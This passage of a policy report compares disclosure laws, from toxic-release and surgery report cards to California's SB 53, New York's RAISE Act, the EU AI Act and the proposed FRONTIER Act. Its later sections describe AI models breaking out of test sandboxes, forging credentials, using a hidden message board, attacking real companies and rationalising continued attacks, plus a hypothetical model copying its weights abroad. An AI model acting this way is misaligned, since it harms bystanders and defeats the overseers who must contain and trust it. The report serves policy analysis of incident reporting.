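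The unit of measurement also matters. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that when state governments selected and published the data for plants in their states, the pounds of chemicals released fell but the risk to health hardly changed. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so a company can reduce its total without reducing the risk.

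Journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, discovered how little anyone was checking the figures. A Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 in 2016 and 5,556 in 2017. Some forms of chromium cause cancer, and there were schools downwind. The figures were public, but there had been no outcry and no enforcement. They were also wrong, because Boeing had counted the chromium materials it bought and forgotten that most of them ended up on aeroplanes or in pollution filters. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had queried the numbers, but Boeing said they were accurate and the agency apparently did not pursue the matter. ProPublica then contacted the 200 plants that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% admitted errors. When the EPA does penalise a plant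 over the inventory, it is almost always for failing to report rather than for reporting a false number.

### Surgeons who may avoid the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery so that patients could avoid bad surgeons and those surgeons would have a reason to improve. But surgeons can also lower their death rates by declining to operate on people who are likely to die. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things that the formula leaves out.

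*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards. It included all heart attack patients, even those who never had surgery, because the death rate among surgical patients would look better if surgeons turned the worst cases away. It found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients, hospitals spent more, and health outcomes got worse overall, especially for the sickest. Patients and hospitals were better matched, but this benefit did not make up for the harm.

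Peterson and colleagues had reached a more favourable view of New York in 1998. They found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among the state's elderly patients between 1987 and 1992, against 19% nationally. Elderly New Yorkers also became more likely to get a bypass after a heart attack and less likely to leave the state for one, which is evidence against a widespread refusal to operate. Dranove and colleagues have the better method for judging the effect on all patients, but only two states had adopted report cards, and any other change in those states at the time could distort the comparison.

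### How the two theories fare

Fung, Graham and Weil are right that people respond to simple information when they are making a choice, as the restaurant sales show. But their leading example does not establish that this response made anyone healthier, and their theory does little to explain why disclosure seems to have worked for water, where customers had no choice to make.

Water reports also fit poorly with Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, which rests mainly on readers being too busy or too confused to use what they get. The utilities improved anyway. If Dranove and colleagues are right, the surgeons' report cards did harm because surgeons paid close attention to the numbers and changed what they did, which is the opposite of the problem Ben-Shahar and Schneider emphasise.

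A third explanation fits the water evidence better. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that information rules change companies' environmental behaviour through legal mechanisms rather than through persuasion or the market. Water reports disclose breaches of existing legal limits to customers. A manager who reads a draft report knows which number is too high, how far it has to fall, and that a regulator can act on it. The Toxics Release Inventory contains no such limit, so a factory can report any quantity and still comply with the disclosure law.

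### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer parallel to AI regulation because it made companies disclose how software behaves. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of its use.

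The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very low one and keep using the tool, though it might then face a discrimination lawsuit under other laws. An employer who breaks Local Law 144 faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

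For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures. The investigators found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The figures don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may have used no such software. Others may have used it and decided that the law did not apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer whose recruiters glance at the software's ranking before they choose can argue that the recruiters make the decision. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer has no tool, has read the rules in a convenient way or is in plain breach,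 which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to decide that the law never covered it.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have asked employers what software they used, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the department received two in the law's first two years. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they rarely know they have grounds to complain. Those who tried might not have got through, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department also checked 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They could not confirm these because they faced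 the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers.

### What frontier AI would need

A water utility can send a sample to a laboratory and get a number that another laboratory can reproduce. Some parts of AI development, such as the computing power used in training or the number of safety incidents, are nearly as easy to measure. A model's danger is harder to measure because the result depends so much on how the model is tested. Alder, the hypothetical developer with the microbe trial, could lower its reported risk by making the model safer or by choosing an easier test, much as a surgeon can choose an easier patient. A rule that specified the test would prevent some of this, but developers might then train their models to do well on that test.

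Somebody also has to be able to act on the report. Bystanders who might catch an engineered disease can't switch to another developer, just as a household with bad water can't switch to another utility. Experience with water suggests that disclosure can still protect them if the report shows that the company has crossed a legal limit and a regulator can respond. For most of the severe risks from frontier models, there is no agreed limit yet.

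False reports need a penalty that companies take seriously, and American food labels show how hard such a penalty is to maintain even when the facts are easy to measure. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to Shen and colleagues. The agency later stopped random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors sometimes sue instead, as the juice company POM Wonderful did over a Coca-Cola drink that it said misled people about how much pomegranate it contained. An AI company might also sue a competitor that exaggerates its safety, but it can't buy the competitor's test records the way a juice company can buy a rival's drink and test it.

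A penalty for false statements is also useless unless someone can prove that a statement was false, and it doesn't apply to an honest report of a careless test, because the report is true. A law that requires Alder to disclose its methods and scores could also require it to keep the underlying records for an inspector to check. Oregon's environmental regulator already makes factories show the calculations behind their emissions figures. In 2016, the federal database listed nearly a ton of chromium compounds released by Boeing's Portland plant, while the company told the state that the plant had released about half a pound of the cancer-causing form.

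## What must AI developers disclose now?

California and the European Union require developers of frontier models to explain how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents to officials. No law sets a maximum level of risk for these models. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main US federal proposal is still before Congress.

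### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money while it has little revenue therefore has lighter duties, however capable its model is.

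The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

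A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses its own thresholds, but it must follow the framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break. A developer can also legally lower its standards if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

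A developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it deploys the model. A smaller developer's report need only cover basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Alder would have to disclose that, in its microbe trial, the volunteers who had the model wrote better plans. It could probably leave out the number of volunteers and their scores, because SB 53 requires only summaries.

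Deployment means making the model available to someone outside the company, so a model that only Alder's staff use needs no transparency report. Large developers must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. Because the rule covers "any assessment", a developer that has made none in that period has nothing to summarise.

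Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts, even if the only harm is property damage, as long as the damage exceeds $1 billion. Only one kind of incident requires no actual harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

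SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The ban applies to blog posts and interviews as well as official reports, but not to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Alder would have a strong defence if its clumsy test had found nothing and it had honestly said so.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish reports and disclose incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

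### New York's RAISE Act

The first version of New York's bill would have banned some releases outright. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead sets rules very close to California's. Its definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are almost identical, and it repeats California's sentence about developers "taking due care". A company that already complies with California's SB 53 has most of the documents it needs to comply with the RAISE Act.

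The biggest difference is the reporting deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could postpone the deadline by delaying its decision about how to classify the event. Lawyers could still argue about which trigger applies. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

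New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which large developers will pay for in proportional shares. The office can write rules and may consider requiring more reports, including further information after an incident. California's emergency office has no comparable general power to add disclosure duties. New York's approach could be more useful as models change, but only if the office hires people who understand the reports.

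Before a large developer can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its contacts and its major owners. For a privately held company, the major owners are everyone with a stake of at least 5%. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

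The attorney general can seek higher penalties for violations of the main duties, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one, although again only from large developers. An injured person can't sue under the RAISE Act over a missing report, but the amended text leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so a negligence claim remains possible. Unlike SB 53, the act doesn't protect employees who report dangers.

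### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more models than either state law. It regulates general-purpose models placed on the EU market and adds stricter duties for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. This partly solves the problem that a regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists.

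The public gets a summary of the content used in training, in a format set by the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The summary lists the main datasets and, for most companies, the top 10% of the internet domains from which they collected data, measured by the amount of content. This is more specific than what California's AB 2013 requires, but researchers still can't tell from it whether a particular document was included.

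A developer must give downstream providers, the firms that build products on its model, enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. A bank that builds a loan adviser on Alder's model, for example, needs to know how the model handles inputs and which uses Alder forbids. The AI Office can ask for more, including how the developer trained and tested the model. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

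A developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still had to obey the Act.

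Signatories to the code must disclose much more than the American laws require. They give the AI Office a safety framework and, normally by the time they release a model, a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The report describes the tests and includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from them, so officials can see what the model did. With Alder's report, they could judge whether the plans were really dangerous and whether the testers had written clumsy prompts. The public gets much less, because signatories publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

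Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

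### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a frontier safety bill passed in Illinois within the same few weeks. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. They presented it as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

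The *FRONTIER Act* uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but it sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI development spending. Under the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also need a safety framework, a yearly outside audit of whether it follows that framework, and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

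The federal bill improves on the state laws by counting spending. A company that has spent $3 billion on research and earned $60 million would be large under the bill but not under the state laws. But the bill requires a company to meet both a spending test and a revenue test, so one that spends billions and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier even if it had the most capable model in the world.

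The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is also much broader than the states'. It includes any unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and any loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended this breadth in the July announcement. An advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and she argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under SB 53, a developer would often not have to disclose an escape like this if nobody was injured.

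The FRONTIER Act is weaker on false statements. It bans knowing falsehoods in transparency reports. It also penalises false information in registration filings and material misrepresentations in the reports that very large developers file after an outside assessment. A misleading claim in an interview would break none of these rules. But the bill's fines could be much larger than the states', and smaller frontier developers could have to pay them too. Each day of a violation counts separately, at up to $1 million a day. If Alder published its transparency report 30 days late, the maximum fine would be about $30 million.

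The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. These powers go well beyond disclosure because they would let officials act on an alarming report.

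In return, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The word "new" could be read in two ways. If it covers only obligations added after the bill becomes law, California and New York could keep their present rules. They probably could not if it covers any obligation a state has created specifically for AI developers. The sponsors' talk of a single standard suggests the second reading. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, which would seem to include ordinary negligence law.

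The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. In September, Mark (2026), in *No AI regulation until next year*, reported that the energy committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI proposal and said the vote might wait until 2027. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill was still a proposal in early December, and if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

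Companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September 2026. It does not replace any of the duties in SB 53 or the AI Act, but it could have some legal effect through SB 53's ban on false statements. If a developer had promised to take a precaution against catastrophic risk and then falsely told the public that it was doing so, California could seek a penalty for the false statement, though not for breaking the promise.

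### The regimes side by side

European regulators are entitled to much more information than American ones, but American laws require developers to publish more about safety. The table gives the main duties for the largest developers.

| | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | EU AI Act (in force) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The public; California's Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office; downstream firms; the public for training data | The public; the Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in |
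| Timing | Report by release; internal-use summary every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Notice within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold; documentation by release; incidents "without undue delay" | Report by release; internal-use summary every three months; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
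| Content | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | Training and test details; risk assessments; public summary of training data | Safety framework; risk assessments and results; audit findings |
| Check | No compulsory audit; protection for whistleblowers | No compulsory audit; the office can add reporting rules | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Yearly audit; licensed assessor for very large developers |
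| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

The most direct way to catch a false or careless report is to repeat the test. Among the laws in force, only the AI Act expressly gives a regulator the power to do this. In California, the attorney general would more likely rely on an employee who comes forward or on a contradiction between Alder's published documents.

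### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, Alder's engineers discover that one of the company's models has copied its own weights to a rented server abroad. Customers in California, New York and the EU already use the model. The engineers close the security gap, but they can't reach the copy. Alder is a large developer under every definition and has signed the EU code. Suppose also that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form and the reporting system is running.

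Nobody has been hurt, so Alder probably has nothing to report yet in California or New York. The weights have escaped and Alder has lost control of the copy, but both laws make these events reportable only once they cause death or injury. If the model had altered its activity logs to hide the copying, Alder might have to report the deception, and its lawyers would then have to decide whether the episode showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The next quarterly summary might mention the escape, but that summary could be almost three months away.

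Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder would have to report by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes a model copying itself out, so the AI Office should receive a report by Saturday 6 March. Officials could then ask the server's owner to shut it down or warn other developers about the security gap.

At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 March, Alder learns that the copy is attacking the computers of a hospital in Lyon and that a patient has died as a result. Both state laws give Alder until 9 a.m. on Thursday to alert an appropriate authority, and the FRONTIER Act would require it to tell a law enforcement agency by the same time. Neither state's definition of an incident requires the death to happen in that state.

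New York's office must receive its report by 9 a.m. on Saturday 13 March. The EU code allows ten days after a death, which makes the report due by 20 March. If the attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the code allows only two days, and the report is due by 12 March. California's deadline is 25 March, more than three weeks after the engineers first saw that the model had got out.

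All these deadlines depend on what Alder knows. If the hospital's investigators need two months to trace the attack to Alder's model, the deadlines that follow from the death will not start until Alder learns of the link or has good reason to believe it exists. Better monitoring might reduce this delay, as might a way for the hospital to report its suspicions directly, but a shorter deadline wouldn't. California and New York both allow members of the public to report incidents, though a hospital may not know that an AI model attacked it.

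The result would be different if a user had made a pathogen with the model's help and 30 people had fallen seriously ill. Alder could reasonably argue that neither state law requires an incident report, because the model had not escaped, deceived Alder or been stolen, and the number of victims was below the 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk. Alder could make the same argument under the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same number. The EU code sets no minimum number of victims, and Alder would have 15 days to report serious harm to health, or ten if someone died.

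After the first report, the EU code requires updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. In California and New York, a developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. The public may learn little from any of these filings. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and publish only annual anonymised summaries. New York's first summary is due in January 2028, almost ten months after the death in Lyon.

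## What have AI disclosures revealed so far?

In the year before SB 53 took effect, most large AI developers became less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of just under 41 out of 100. The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, when the index began.

The researchers score each company on indicators, which are specific pieces of information it could publish about how it built its flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it. For example, they ask for the five main sources for each way of acquiring training data. They asked the companies to report on their own practices. Most did, but the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

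IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect the big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, publicity has not yet started the "race to the top" hoped for by Bommasani, who co-wrote both the index and the California report.

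Part of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators in 2025 and scored Chinese companies for the first time, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Still, some companies' scores fell much more than others under the same new indicators. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. Some companies have also stopped publishing facts they used to publish, which is the clearest sign of a real decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025.

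Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the models' effect on the economy. They were more willing to publish test results, but often left out the methods. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

### Why a high score is not a safety rating

The index counts disclosures regardless of what they contain. Alder, the hypothetical developer, would get the same credit for publishing its microbe trial whether or not it had installed a filter. IBM's score shows that it is unusually open, but not whether its models are safer than OpenAI's.

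The index can also miss a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own staff, because it focuses on flagship models. In July 2026, an unreleased model of this kind drove a break-in at another company.

### Models that broke into real systems

Developers test a model's hacking ability by giving it a practice target and asking it to steal a secret piece of text, called a flag. They usually switch off some safeguards to see the model's full ability, and rely on a sealed environment to keep it from reaching real computers. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the internet during such tests and broke into real organisations' systems.

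OpenAI's case was the most elaborate. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of its research model were stuck on very hard test problems. They reached the internet through flaws in a service that installs software packages, and used the same service as a message board to share what they had found. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

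Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. The staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

The announcement came two days after the alert, which is quick, but one OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the managers who dealt with it did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. They had the service rebuilt, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out. If a law had required OpenAI to report what it knew in June, the people writing the report would not have known what that team had seen.

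OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents, the oldest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

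The July review missed an older break-in, from January 2026. Staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Meta's incident seems to have become public through a leak. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had changed another company's internal systems. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the hack on 5 August and blamed an error by its testing partner.

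Google's model broke into three companies in May. In one case it guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used login details it had found in a public repository. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Irregular, the company that ran the tests, said it had notified in late July all the developers involved.

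The delays look very different depending on when one starts counting.

| Developer | From the break-in to the developer's public statement | From learning of it to the public statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 10 days | 2 days |
| Anthropic (first three) | At least 3 months for the oldest | 6 days |
| Anthropic (fourth) | About 8 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| Meta | Not public | Probably 1–2 weeks |
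| Google | About 4 months | About 7 weeks |

Apart from Google, the developers disclosed the break-ins fairly soon after discovering them. Discovering them took far longer, because nobody was reading the records. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

### What other developers learned

The disclosures helped prevent harm, much as Bommasani and colleagues hope incident reporting will. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic told Irregular about the misconfiguration on 27 July. Irregular also built tests for Meta and Google, and it told Sabin that the same security issues had caused Google's incidents. By September it said it had fixed all the problems it knew of on its side. Each company in the chain learned that a supposedly sealed test might have an open internet connection, and could act on that.

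Disclosing quickly made early accounts less accurate. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had not really departed from what their developers wanted. The models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. Anthropic revised that view in its September assessment, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had relied too heavily on what it said it believed.

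The July report had also described a reassuring episode in which Anthropic's newest model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When researchers reran the episode from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

A regulator who received only the July report would have had the wrong explanation. This is a good reason to require follow-up reports, as the EU code does; California leaves them optional. Reports published at a model's release would have been even less useful. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards, but it admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of anything this severe.

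### Responses in Washington and Brussels

At first the pressure to disclose was informal. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies wanted OpenAI to publish more about how the hack had happened. OpenAI released a full technical report on 26 August. In an August letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) welcomed the company's preliminary findings but warned about the risks of using unreleased models internally with reduced safeguards. Erin Houchin also cited an escape, apparently OpenAI's, when she defended the FRONTIER Act's broad definition of an incident.

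The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation over the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models.

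The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers, but the organisations whose systems the models entered were mostly bystanders, so its powers are an awkward fit. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it may build a case on what the companies told customers about safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic published the earliest and fullest accounts, and they were the first companies the FTC subpoenaed. Google had kept quiet for about seven weeks, and by late October the FTC had not confirmed any subpoena to it. The agency says more demands will follow, and it may have had other reasons to start with OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company lawyer deciding whether to publish the next incident could reasonably conclude that staying quiet is safer.

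The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It first read the documents the companies had volunteered. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

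A second round of questions covered how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to the Taiwanese report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). A Commission spokesperson refused to disclose the number of incidents. Officials may therefore know of more break-ins than the public does, or know that there were no others.

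*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open before the end of the month, though the decision might slip to January. So far the Commission has not found a breach or fined either company.

The Commission may not have the power to act on the incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks this exemption plainly covers them. According to 黃, an unnamed Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face has European customers. The Commission could also treat the episode as a failure to assess risk properly, which would make the exemption less useful to the companies. If Scannell is right, the strictest disclosure law in force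 doesn't cover the most serious known incidents of 2026.

### California's first year under SB 53

SB 53 probably did not require a report on most of these break-ins. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI's case is less clear because a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials and set up a hidden message board. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, since this test was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but its lawyers could still argue that nothing the agents did came close to killing 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

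Outsiders can't check how OpenAI resolved the question, because incident reports to the state are confidential and California's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Anthropic's mistaken explanation in July would almost certainly not count as a false statement under SB 53, which protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaching it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following the company's own safety framework. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models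 that could also work on their own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

Because developers write their own frameworks, a dispute like this depends on what the company meant by its own words. A regulator would have to show that OpenAI's reading was wrong before it could ask whether the missing safeguards mattered.

### Training data

Training data was already one of the least transparent topics in the index when California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. Shen and colleagues distinguish between describing training data and giving access to it. AB 2013 requires only descriptions, such as the number of data points, where they came from, and whether they include copyrighted or personal information. Developers could give access by letting people ask whether a particular document is in the dataset, showing them a sample, or opening all of it.

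Someone who posted on a medical forum can learn from the developer's summary that the training data contain personal information, but not whether any of it came from their posts.

Shen and colleagues identify two problems besides this mismatch between aims and disclosures. They call one the "enforcement gap". To verify a summary, an investigator has to establish that the developer used the data it listed and that it listed everything it used. The second is much harder because the investigator has to guess which unlisted sources to look for. Some claims concern things that leave no trace in the model. For example, questioning a chatbot won't reveal whether the people who labelled its training data were paid what the developer reported, so complaints may have to come from the workers themselves.

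The other problem is an "outcome gap", where even an accurate summary may not change how a developer collects data. Irregular could fix a misconfigured test as soon as it heard about it, but an AB 2013 summary doesn't identify a specific problem that a reader could ask the developer to fix.

### What outside tests add

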